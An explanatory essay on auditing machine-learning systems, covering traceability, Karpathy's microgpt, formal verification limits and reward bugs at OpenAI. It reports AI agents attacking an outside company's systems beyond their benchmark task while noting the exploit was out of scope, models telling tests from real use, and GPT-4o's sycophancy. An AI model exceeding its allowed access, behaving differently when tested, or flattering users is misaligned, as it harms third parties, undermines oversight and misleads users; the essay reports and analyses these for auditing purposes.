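# Why simple training code produces models that are hard to audit, and what verification can guarantee

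## What developers write, what training produces and what an audit checks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, which are chains of arithmetic whose results depend on a large store of numbers. Engineers write the arithmetic, but the numbers come from training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the output fits a set of examples. The training program can be short (a complete one for a small language model fits in about 200 lines), but there may be billions of numbers, and nobody can read them as instructions.

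An auditor of such a system has to ask how much checking the program reveals about the model it produced. Many people now use these systems. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead, put ChatGPT's active users at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months.

### How auditors check ordinary software

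A simple cash machine might have one requirement, which is never to pay out more than the customer's balance. Its program contains a line that compares the requested amount with the balance and refuses the withdrawal if the amount is larger. An auditor can read that line to see whether it compares the right things, and can test it by requesting 50 from an account that holds 40. They can also prove that, for any amount and balance, the program releases cash only when the amount is no larger than the balance. This last method is called formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification (a precise statement of what it must do) for every input in a stated set.

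Engineers call the link between a requirement and a line of code traceability. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, requires project managers to keep such links in both directions for the most critical classes of software, from requirements through design and code to tests. Engineers can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody has implemented, and backwards to find "orphan" elements, which are pieces of design or code with no requirement behind them. The team then has to decide whether each orphan belongs there.

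DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, similarly requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, according to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023). For more critical software, the current version, DO-178C, also requires developers to measure coverage by running the tests based on the requirements and looking for code that never executed. Such code suggests either a missing test or a function that isn't in the requirements.

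None of this guarantees good software, since the requirement itself may be wrong. But someone who wants to know what the cash machine will do with an overdrawn account can look at the part of the program that handles that case.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs other numbers. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters. A programmer chooses the layout of the layers, called the architecture.

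Suppose a network has to estimate how many minutes a car journey takes from its length in kilometres and the number of traffic lights on the way. Its whole computation is:

estimate = w₁ × kilometres + w₂ × lights

Training has to find w₁ and w₂. The program starts from arbitrary values, say w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3. The first journey in the data covered 2 kilometres, passed 1 light and took 3 minutes. The network's estimate is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 minutes, which is 2.3 minutes too low.

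The program turns that miss into a score, the loss, which grows as the estimate gets worse. Here the loss is the square of the error, 2.3² = 5.29. Next the program works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. If w₁ went up by 0.01, the estimate would rise to 0.72 and the loss would fall to about 5.20, a rate of roughly −9.2 per unit of w₁. Calculus gives the rate exactly: 2 × (estimate − truth) × kilometres = 2 × (−2.3) × 2 = −9.2. For w₂ the same formula, with lights in place of kilometres, gives −4.6. These rates together make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and with a step size of 0.05 the update is:

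| Weight | Before | Update | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.05 × (−9.2) | 0.96 |
| w₂ | −0.3 | −0.3 − 0.05 × (−4.6) | −0.07 |

For the same journey, the network now estimates 1.85 minutes, and the loss is about 1.32, a quarter of what it was. The program repeats this for the next journey, and over many journeys the weights move towards values that fit most of them. The programmer wrote the formula, the loss and the update rule, but the network learned the delay for a red light from the journeys.

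Large models learn by the same kind of step. A language model takes a sequence of small pieces of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is high when the piece that actually came next had a low probability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, for instance on a specialist set of texts, or by reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with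 the results.

A later audit may depend on the starting values. A training program normally draws them from a pseudorandom number generator, a routine that expands one number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed also fixes other random choices, such as the order of the examples. The training code is the program, the training recipe is the program with its data and settings, and a training run is one execution of the recipe from one seed. Two runs from the same seed can still end in slightly different weights, because different machines may round the same arithmetic differently.

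### Where the trace breaks

An auditor might need to check that a chatbot never tells a user that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol when it is not. No line of the training code carries out this requirement. The code loads text, multiplies arrays of numbers, computes a loss and updates the weights. The program that runs the finished model has no such line either, and it performs the same multiplications for a question about painkillers as for a request for a poem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

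Strictly speaking, the trace already fails in the two-weight example, where no line of code states how many minutes a traffic light adds. A reader can still look up w₂ after training and know what it stands for, because it multiplies a named quantity. In a network with many layers, most weights multiply the results of earlier multiplications, which have no names.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined which objectives of DO-178C, the aviation software standard, a neural network could meet. They consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to functions of the model, so a network fails the traceability objectives. It passes the coverage objectives too easily for the result to be informative. In an ordinary program, coverage shows which branches the tests never ran. A network's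 program hardly branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single randomly picked input exercised 100% of the code. The differences in behaviour are all in the weights, which the coverage measure ignores.

DO-178C allows for data files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code, and a network's weights could be treated as one. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is feasible for a short table and, in the judgement of Dmitriev and colleagues, impossible for a large network. Their solution is limited to less critical software. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. At level D, the standard drops the objectives for detailed requirements, which are the objectives a network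 cannot meet. A developer can then comply by testing the network against its overall requirements. This works because the standard requires less when less is at risk, and it does not make the weights easier to understand.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) correctly points out that the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights, but it puts much of the blame on networks being non-deterministic. That seems the lesser problem. A network with frozen weights and no random choices in how it picks its output is a fixed calculation, as repeatable as any other apart from rounding. Even a perfectly repeatable network would have no line that an auditor could match to the requirement about medicine.

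Regulators have begun to replace the single chain from requirement to code with several separate checks. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, working with the company Daedalean on a runway-detection system, recommended that developers trace the data to its origins, show that the learning is repeatable and converges, and verify the finished model separately.

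### Testing some inputs and proving something about all of them

Even without a trace, an auditor can examine what a finished network does. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe two tiny networks that have the same structure and differ only in their weights. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes three intermediate values, replaces any negative ones with zero, and combines the three into one output.

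With the first set of weights the output works out as:

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0)

The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is the larger number, the total is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Otherwise, the total is 0 + x₂ = x₂. Either way, the network returns the larger of its two inputs. This proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers without anyone running the network.

The second set of weights consists of decimals such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what the network computes. Each row below gives the network's output for one pair. The first three outputs are from the notes, and the other two are hand calculations from the same weights.

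| Input | Larger number | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 3.049 |
| 4, 9 | 9 | 9.026 |
| 4, 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
| 93, 4 | 93 | 96.55 |
| −5, −7 | −5 | 2.07 |

A tester who stopped after three rows would probably report that this network also finds the larger number, with a small error. But swapping the two numbers in the third pair makes the error much larger, and the answers for negative numbers are wildly wrong. Here too, we can use the weights for a proof, this time that the network is wrong about every pair of negative numbers. It multiplies its three intermediate values, which can't be below zero, by positive weights and then adds 0.07, so its output is never less than 0.07.

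Testing therefore shows how a model behaves on the inputs that testers tried, and they can only guess that it behaves similarly on the rest. For large models this guess is often poor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. It adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. When a model does this, even a large set of test inputs may be unrepresentative.

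Proof has a different weakness. It needs a specification, such as "return the larger number." Bollig notes that a full specification for a network that sorts photographs of animals would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could write that down would probably not need the network. People can specify narrower properties, for example that a small change to a picture does not entirely change the network's answer. Similarly, the requirement about medicine and alcohol is clear enough to a pharmacist, but no one has a formula that picks out every sentence that would violate it.

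### Three claims an audit can support

People who say that a model "has passed an audit" may mean any of three quite different things.

An implementation claim is a claim that the training code computes what its specification requires. In the journey example, one such claim is that the program squares the difference between the estimate and the true value. An auditor can settle this claim with the methods that work for a cash machine.

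A provenance claim is a claim that a particular file of weights came from a specific program, dataset and seed. For example, a company might claim that the model it sells came from running version 3 of its published code on a published text dataset with seed 42. Reading the code cannot establish this, because the company could have run something else.

A behaviour claim describes what the finished model does over a stated range of inputs. Two examples are "for any two numbers between −100 and 100, the network returns the larger" and "the chatbot never calls a dangerous combination of medicine and alcohol safe, whatever the user types". Without the range, one cannot tell whether a bad answer refutes the claim or falls outside it.

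One of these claims can be true while another is false. A program with a bug can produce weights whose origin is beyond doubt, and a model from undocumented sources may behave perfectly well. For someone auditing code, the most important case is a model that behaves wrongly even though its code and provenance are in order. Suppose a developer had trained the second of Bollig's networks only on pairs of positive numbers in which the second number was usually the larger. The code squares the errors and updates the weights correctly, so the implementation claim holds. The developer publishes the program, the pairs and the seed, and anyone who repeats the run gets the same weights, so the provenance claim holds as well. The network still returns 2.07 for −5 and −7, and an auditor would find no faulty line in the code, because the program did what it should with the examples it had.

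Claims about how the largest models behave also fail, and the consequences can be more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) were supposed to solve a coding benchmark but instead targeted the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote from the text one agent generated as it worked, which described the exploit as "outside intended scope" and concluded that the agents should continue. VandeHei and Allen focus on what the agents did, and mention no bug in the training code and no doubt about where the weights came from. The incident would be just as alarming if the code and the origin of the weights had both passed inspection.

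## A language model in 200 lines: why reading the program does not reveal the model

Training code reveals little about the model it produces, which is easiest to see when the code is short enough to read in full. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line Python program that trains a small language model and then generates text with it, using no outside libraries. In *microgpt*, he presents it as the full algorithm of a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and adds that "everything else is just efficiency".

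The model generates first names. The program downloads a list of 32,033 names and shuffles it. It then assigns a number to each distinct character in the list, which gives the 26 lower-case letters, and adds one more number to mark the start and end of a name. The resulting 27 symbols are called tokens. The name "emma" becomes a sequence of six tokens: the marker, e, m, m, a and the marker again. The model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, so "emma" provides five training examples, the last of which is to predict the marker that ends the name.

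For each token, the network looks up 16 numbers for the letter and 16 for its position in the name, then adds the two rows together. An attention stage then mixes in numbers from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the weights. This is the only stage where earlier letters can affect the prediction. The next stage expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces negative numbers with zero and reduces the result to 16. A final table turns these into 27 scores, and a standard formula, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities.

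This description is enough to count the weights. The letter table has 27 × 16 weights, the position table 16 × 16, and the final table 27 × 16. Attention uses four 16 × 16 grids, and the stage after it uses two 64 × 16 grids. The total is 432 + 256 + 432 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 4,192 weights.

A few dozen lines compute the gradients. For every addition or multiplication, the program records the inputs and the rate at which the result changes with each one. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying these rates along each path and adding them where paths meet. One of Karpathy's examples is L = a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. Since a affects L by two paths, its rate is 3 + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004.

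Training takes 1,000 steps, each on one name. The loss for each letter is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct letter, and the program averages this over the name. It then adjusts all 4,192 weights with Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that also uses each weight's recent gradients. The loss starts near 3.3, or ln 27, which is the loss of a model that gives all 27 tokens equal probability. It ends around 2.37, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 11 for the correct letter. The run takes about a minute on Karpathy's laptop. The finished model produces names such as "anna", "lara", "karai" and "vialan".

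### What a reader can and cannot find in the code

Quite a lot is visible without running anything, including some facts that a casual user of the model would probably miss.

| Question | From reading the code | From running it |
|---|---|---|
| How many names does training use? | 1,000 of the 32,033, one per step | The same |
| How long can an invented name be? | At most 16 letters | 3 to 6 letters in Karpathy's 20 samples |
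| Could the model produce a particular insult? | Yes, if it has no more than 16 letters | How likely it is |
| How well does the model predict? | The loss should start near 3.3 | It ends near 2.37 |
| Which letters tend to go together? | Nothing | The patterns in the names |

The answer about insults follows from softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero whatever the weights are, unless the computer rounds a tiny value down to zero. So an auditor can reject the claim "this model will never produce that word" after reading a few lines, but cannot tell from the code whether the word will turn up once in a hundred names or once in a trillion.

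Reading the code also helps with interpreting the output. The program prints the loss for a single name at each step, and some names are harder to predict than others, so the last printed loss is a poor way to compare two models. Kartones, in *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, ran a slightly modified copy and got a final loss of 2.65, but that is not good evidence that the model is worse than one with a final loss of 2.37.

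The reader won't find anything about names in the program. Karpathy lists some patterns that this kind of training picks up, including that "qu" tends to appear together and that names rarely have three consonants in a row. No line of the program contains either pattern. Even the alphabet comes from the data file. If someone replaces the file with a list of cities or Pokémon, the same 200 lines produce a model of those instead, so reading the code alone cannot reveal which model it produced.

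An auditor also needs the exact data used for training. The code in Karpathy's post downloads whatever version of the list of names is current, while the complete file, Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026), points to one fixed version and sets the seed to 42. The program, the fixed list and the seed together determine the weights, apart from differences in rounding. But someone who has read the program and all 32,033 names still doesn't know what the 4,192 weights will be.

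### Understanding the learning rule instead of the weights

The trained weights may be the wrong place to look for understanding. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we understand such networks through their code and learning rules. Practitioners can teach the code to students, modify it and use it to build networks for new tasks. They can also inspect every weight of a trained network, but they can't say how it tells a cat from a dog.

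Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to describe compactly, because the world is full of unrelated facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A system that knows as much as an adult has to store facts like these somewhere, whatever notation it uses. Lillicrap and Kording therefore divide a network into a few principles that people can grasp and a mass of learned detail that they can't.

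I find this convincing for balloons, but Go doesn't fit so well.

The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in such games by playing against itself, without learning from any human games. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of the game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the resulting models are large. The detail in the models' weights came entirely from computation, not from data about the outside world. In a strict sense, then, the rules plus the learning algorithm are a compact description of expert play, but not one that a person could use while playing.

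Lillicrap and Kording are also describing the kind of understanding an engineer needs. Someone who knows the learning rule can build another network, but an auditor wants to know what a particular trained network will do. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact language for describing trained networks, and researchers have since compactly described some very small ones, including one that learned modular addition.

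### A short description that leaves all the work to do

Algorithmic information theory gives "compact description" an exact meaning. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. K(x | y) is the same measure for programs that also receive y as input.

Let w be a file of trained weights and D the training data. Suppose that the arithmetic is fixed, so that every operation rounds in the same way each time. Running the training code on D with the right seed then outputs exactly w, which means that:

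K(w | D) ≤ length of code + length of seed + c

The constant c covers the translation between programming languages and does not depend on w. Python stores each of microgpt's weights in 8 bytes, so together they take up 33,536 bytes. If the 200 lines of code average 40 characters, they take up about 8,000 bytes. The difference is much greater for a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because adding weights hardly lengthens the code.

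Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much information a model has absorbed. They describe the weights by the training process that produced them, because the length of a plain list of the weights can greatly overstate the information they contain. Their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. In microgpt, the loss starts about 0.93 nats (1.34 bits) per prediction above its final level. With 1,000 names and roughly seven predictions per name, the area can't be much more than 9,400 bits, or just over a kilobyte. Finzi and colleagues warn that this method is a heuristic, but the figure is far below the 33 kilobytes the weights occupy.

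None of this makes the weights easier to understand. An impractical but simple way to train a network would be to draw random sets of weights until one fit all the training examples. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the seed and the number of draws are enough to describe such a solution. "Seed 42, draw 8,113,204" would identify every weight in the network, but an auditor could not tell from that description how the network treats a new input.

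A short description can also specify a number without revealing its digits. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts an example that Adleman gave in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1. The phrase specifies exactly one number, but a reader who wants its last digit has to find the factor first.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of the computation that such descriptions leave to be done. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. Any program that produces the object quickly must therefore contain information that a shorter, slower program could compute.

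The obvious fast way to produce microgpt's weights is to run a program that contains all 33,536 bytes of them and prints them. Someone who already has the names could instead use the training program, which is about 25,000 bytes shorter but takes a minute to run. Unless some other program is both fast and short, the weights are deep relative to the names. Such a program may exist for some networks. For example, a person could write down the weights of Bollig's first network, which returns the larger of two numbers, without any training. Nobody knows of such a program for large language models.

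Bennett treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation. In this sense, the training code explains only the model's history, so it is more relevant to claims about the model's provenance than to claims about its behaviour.

The length of a program also doesn't show how complicated its product will be. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off and change according to a fixed rule. Each rule states what a cell does for the eight possible states of itself and its two neighbours, so it fits in one byte. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Although the three programs are equally short and do the same amount of computing, the models learned rule 15 quickly, improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30,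 whose results were effectively random to them.

### Rice's theorem and networks of a fixed size

Some researchers argue that verifying AI systems is mathematically impossible. Many rely on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

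The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Given any program M, we can build a chatbot that first runs M and then gives a forbidden answer if and only if M stops. A checker that could determine for every chatbot whether it ever gives a forbidden answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

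Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and stress that it is about arbitrary programs. A standard neural network is much more limited because it performs a fixed number of operations and always halts. If its input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and examine each output, provided that someone has supplied a computable test for acceptable outputs.

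While microgpt generates a name, it only ever receives the start marker followed by up to 15 letters, which gives about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible inputs. Checking them all at a billion per second would take around 55,000 years. A laptop could, however, calculate the exact probability of every possible name of one to four letters, since there are only 475,254. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, which is far too many to list. Cleverer methods can deal with many inputs at once, and the case of an aircraft collision-avoidance network illustrates how much computation they need.

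An agent runs a network in a loop and lets it save notes, call other programs and act on the results. With unlimited memory and running time, an agent can be as powerful as a general-purpose computer, and Rice's theorem applies to such agents as a class. Melo and colleagues recommend guaranteeing that the agent stops, for instance by ending the run after a set number of steps. Microgpt already has this guarantee because its generating loop never goes past 16 letters. Real memory is also finite, so questions about an agent's behavior are decidable in principle, but a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, far too many to check one by one.

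Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. But he argues that a guarantee for a system that rewrites itself would have to cover every finite system it might become. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

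These theorems are correct, but they only rule out a method that works for every system, and an auditor usually doesn't need one. Rice's theorem also applies to the language the cash machine program is written in. No tool can decide for every program in that language whether it ever pays out too much, but an auditor can still prove that this one doesn't. Similarly, a designer can choose an agent whose behaviour is provable, or allow an agent to change itself only when a proof accompanies the change. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and argues that each one sacrifices generality, speed or exactness. Those losses are real, but a designer who accepts them can still verify some properties of the agent.

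### What Hasan's theorem leaves provable

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives another impossibility argument. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and a safety policy as a single string x. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Let T be a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan proves that, for all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

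To prove this, suppose that T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. We could then write a program that goes through T's proofs until it finds one of such a statement for a given n, and outputs the x in that statement. The program needs to contain only T, the search procedure and n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n, which is less than n when n is large. But the program outputs x, so K(x) is also less than n, which contradicts what T proved.

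Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the proof uses nothing about P except that it appears in the statement. Replacing "complies with the policy" with "is a string of zeros and ones" gives the same theorem, even though every x has that property. The unprovable part is K(x) > n, and Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a theory can prove such claims only up to some limit.

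Suppose a policy requires a car's stopping distance to be less than the gap in front of it, and a computer records both distances to a thousand random digits. The record almost certainly has very high complexity, but anyone can check compliance by comparing the two numbers from the left until they differ, and this comparison is easy to turn into a formal proof. It may be impossible to prove that the digits have no shorter description, but checking that the car is safe under this policy doesn't require that proof.

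Complexity alone does not make a statement unprovable. The mathematician Cristian Calude shows this with a simpler example. Ordinary arithmetic proves every statement of the form "n + 1 = 1 + n", and there is no upper limit on how complex these statements get as n varies. Hasan's proposed remedy relies on P(x) being provable even when it is complex, because it asks each system to attach a proof of P(x) to its output. Some policies may well have compliant cases that a given theory can't certify, but showing this would take a separate argument about the policy itself.

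Hasan also attributes the limit to the verifier's finite "descriptive capacity". This claim calls for caution too, because Raatikainen, in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, rejects the common view that the limit in Chaitin's theorem reflects the complexity, and hence the strength, of the theory.

### How long real training code is

The discussion so far has assumed a short program, but microgpt is a teaching example, and Karpathy's more practical programs are longer. nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023). nanochat covers the whole path from raw text to a chatbot with a web page, and can train a basic model for around $100. It has about 8,000 lines according to Willison (2025), and about 15,000 according to *Nanochat*, a guide to the project. These counts leave out PyTorch, the library that performs the arithmetic, and the software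 that runs the chips.

Companies that train the largest models add much more code. Karpathy lists systems that remove duplicates from trillions of tokens of text, filter the text for quality and combine different sources. Other code splits the work across thousands of chips and uses low-precision numbers to save time. Karpathy says none of this alters the core algorithm, and that seems right, because a reader who understands microgpt knows what the large program does at each step. But nobody could check the large program in an afternoon, and a fault in the filtering or in the communication between chips could change the model without changing the core algorithm.

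The description-length argument also needs some amendment at this scale, because it depends on fixed arithmetic. A large cluster may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and so round them differently. An exact description of the weights would then have to include a record of those differences.

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, so it is harder to assume that a person has read every line or can explain why it is there. But the traceability rules for ordinary software apply to this code too, and an auditor can still review it or prove things about it.

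During reinforcement learning, something has to score the model's answers. Karpathy mentions humans, an algorithm or another "judge" model as possibilities. If a model does the scoring, its weights are part of the training recipe. The code that calls it may be clear, but the reward model's scoring standard is in those weights, which also came out of training.

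## A reward with the wrong sign: what code review and proofs about code catch

Some faults in a model do come from a wrong line of code, and an auditor who reads or tests the code has a fair chance of finding them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one such fault at OpenAI. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each continuation a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to write continuations with high scores.

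Left to itself, this kind of training tends to find text that scores well and makes no sense. In one trial, a sentiment classifier took the place of the labellers and nothing held the model back, and it wrote phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

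Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. The original GPT-2 writes y with probability ρ(y | x), and the model in training does so with probability π(y | x). The logarithm's average over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far π has moved from ρ, so researchers call this term a KL penalty. For the happy-continuation task, the program adjusted β to keep the divergence near 10. At that level, the model's typical continuation is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable as under the original GPT-2.

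The model that gets the highest average R has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

A high score makes a continuation more likely, but one that GPT-2 would almost never write stays rare unless its score is extremely high.

### What the flipped signs did

During a refactor, a rewrite meant to tidy code without changing what it does, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Reversing a penalty on incoherence ought to make the text worse, but their explanation makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty. Reversing R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which favours text that labellers dislike and also text that GPT-2 would never write. Reversing the penalty a second time restores its proper sign and leaves −r − β log(π/ρ).

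An example with invented numbers shows how much the second flip matters. Suppose β is 1 and only four continuations are possible. The last three columns give the probabilities that maximise each objective.

| Continuation | GPT-2's probability | Score r | Intended objective | All of R reversed | Only r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 30% | 2 | 76% | 0% | 1% |
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 0% | 14% |
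| Sexually explicit | 1% | −6 | below 0.001% | 0% | 85% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001% | 0 | below 0.001% | 100% | below 0.001% |

If all of R is reversed, the best strategy is to put all the probability on the continuation with the highest value of −r − β log ρ. That value is 10.6 for the explicit text and 13.8 for the gibberish, which scores higher because its original probability was one in a million. If only r is reversed, the gibberish stays rare and the explicit text becomes the most likely output, because its weight is now 0.01 × e⁶, or about 4, compared with 0.69 for the neutral text.

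The 2019 run had the same result as the last column. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper, describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when the run had finished.

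Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop a bad training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line. This seems sensible, because the labelling interface they describe only let a labeller send back the number of the best continuation. A labeller shown four obscene continuations could pick the least bad one, but had no button for reporting that something had gone wrong.

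### Review, a test or a proof?

The implementation claim was false because the program did not compute what its designers had specified. Any of the usual methods for checking software might have exposed the error.

A reviewer could have seen the change, but signs are easy to get wrong in this kind of program. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, most optimisers minimise a loss, and so a correct program contains a minus sign somewhere between the two. A reviewer has to know which convention each function follows. The paper itself has a sign slip. It prints the loss for the reward model as the average of

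log [e^(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ e^(r(x, yᵢ))]

where y_b is the continuation that the labeller preferred. A loss is something to minimise, and anyone who minimised this one as printed would teach the reward model to give the preferred continuation the lowest score. The formula needs a minus sign in front. The paper has eight authors, and probably all of them know this formula well enough to read the missing sign into it.

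A unit test, which automatically checks one small piece of code, would have been more reliable. For a continuation with r = 2, β = 0.1, log π = −10 and log ρ = −12, the correct reward is 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8, but the buggy program would have returned −2.2. Such a test takes a moment to run, though it would miss a sign that flips later, when another function passes the reward to the optimiser.

Two broader tests would cover that case. The first is to run the old and new programs on the same stored examples and compare their weight updates. A refactor shouldn't change any results, so a developer can catch the error without working out which sign is right. The second is a short training run with a known answer. Ziegler and colleagues already had one, in the experiment that used a sentiment classifier in place of the labellers. Repeating it on the new code would have shown the classifier's score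 going down instead of up. The KL divergence would probably have looked normal, because the penalty was still working.

A proof would also have caught the bug if someone had first written down, with the right signs, the objective the program was supposed to maximise. The proof would have failed at the step where the signs disagreed. But a developer who copied the reward model's loss from the paper into the specification would have had to put the sign error into the program for the proof to succeed. For this bug, I would compare the old and new code, which takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's formula being right.

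### GPT-4o: new rewards and no reported bug

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

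OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, published on 2 May, gave more detail about the rewards. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

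Neither post mentions a bug, and changing the weights in a mixed reward can favor flattery without one. In an invented example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.54. If each signal has half the weight, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer wins whenever the primary signal has less than four sevenths of the weight. A reviewer comparing the programs for these two weightings would see one number change, and both programs would add up the rewards correctly.

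Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on stored test questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations it used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy, though some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

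OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it was a poor check on a model that had just been trained on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous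 version, which took about a day.

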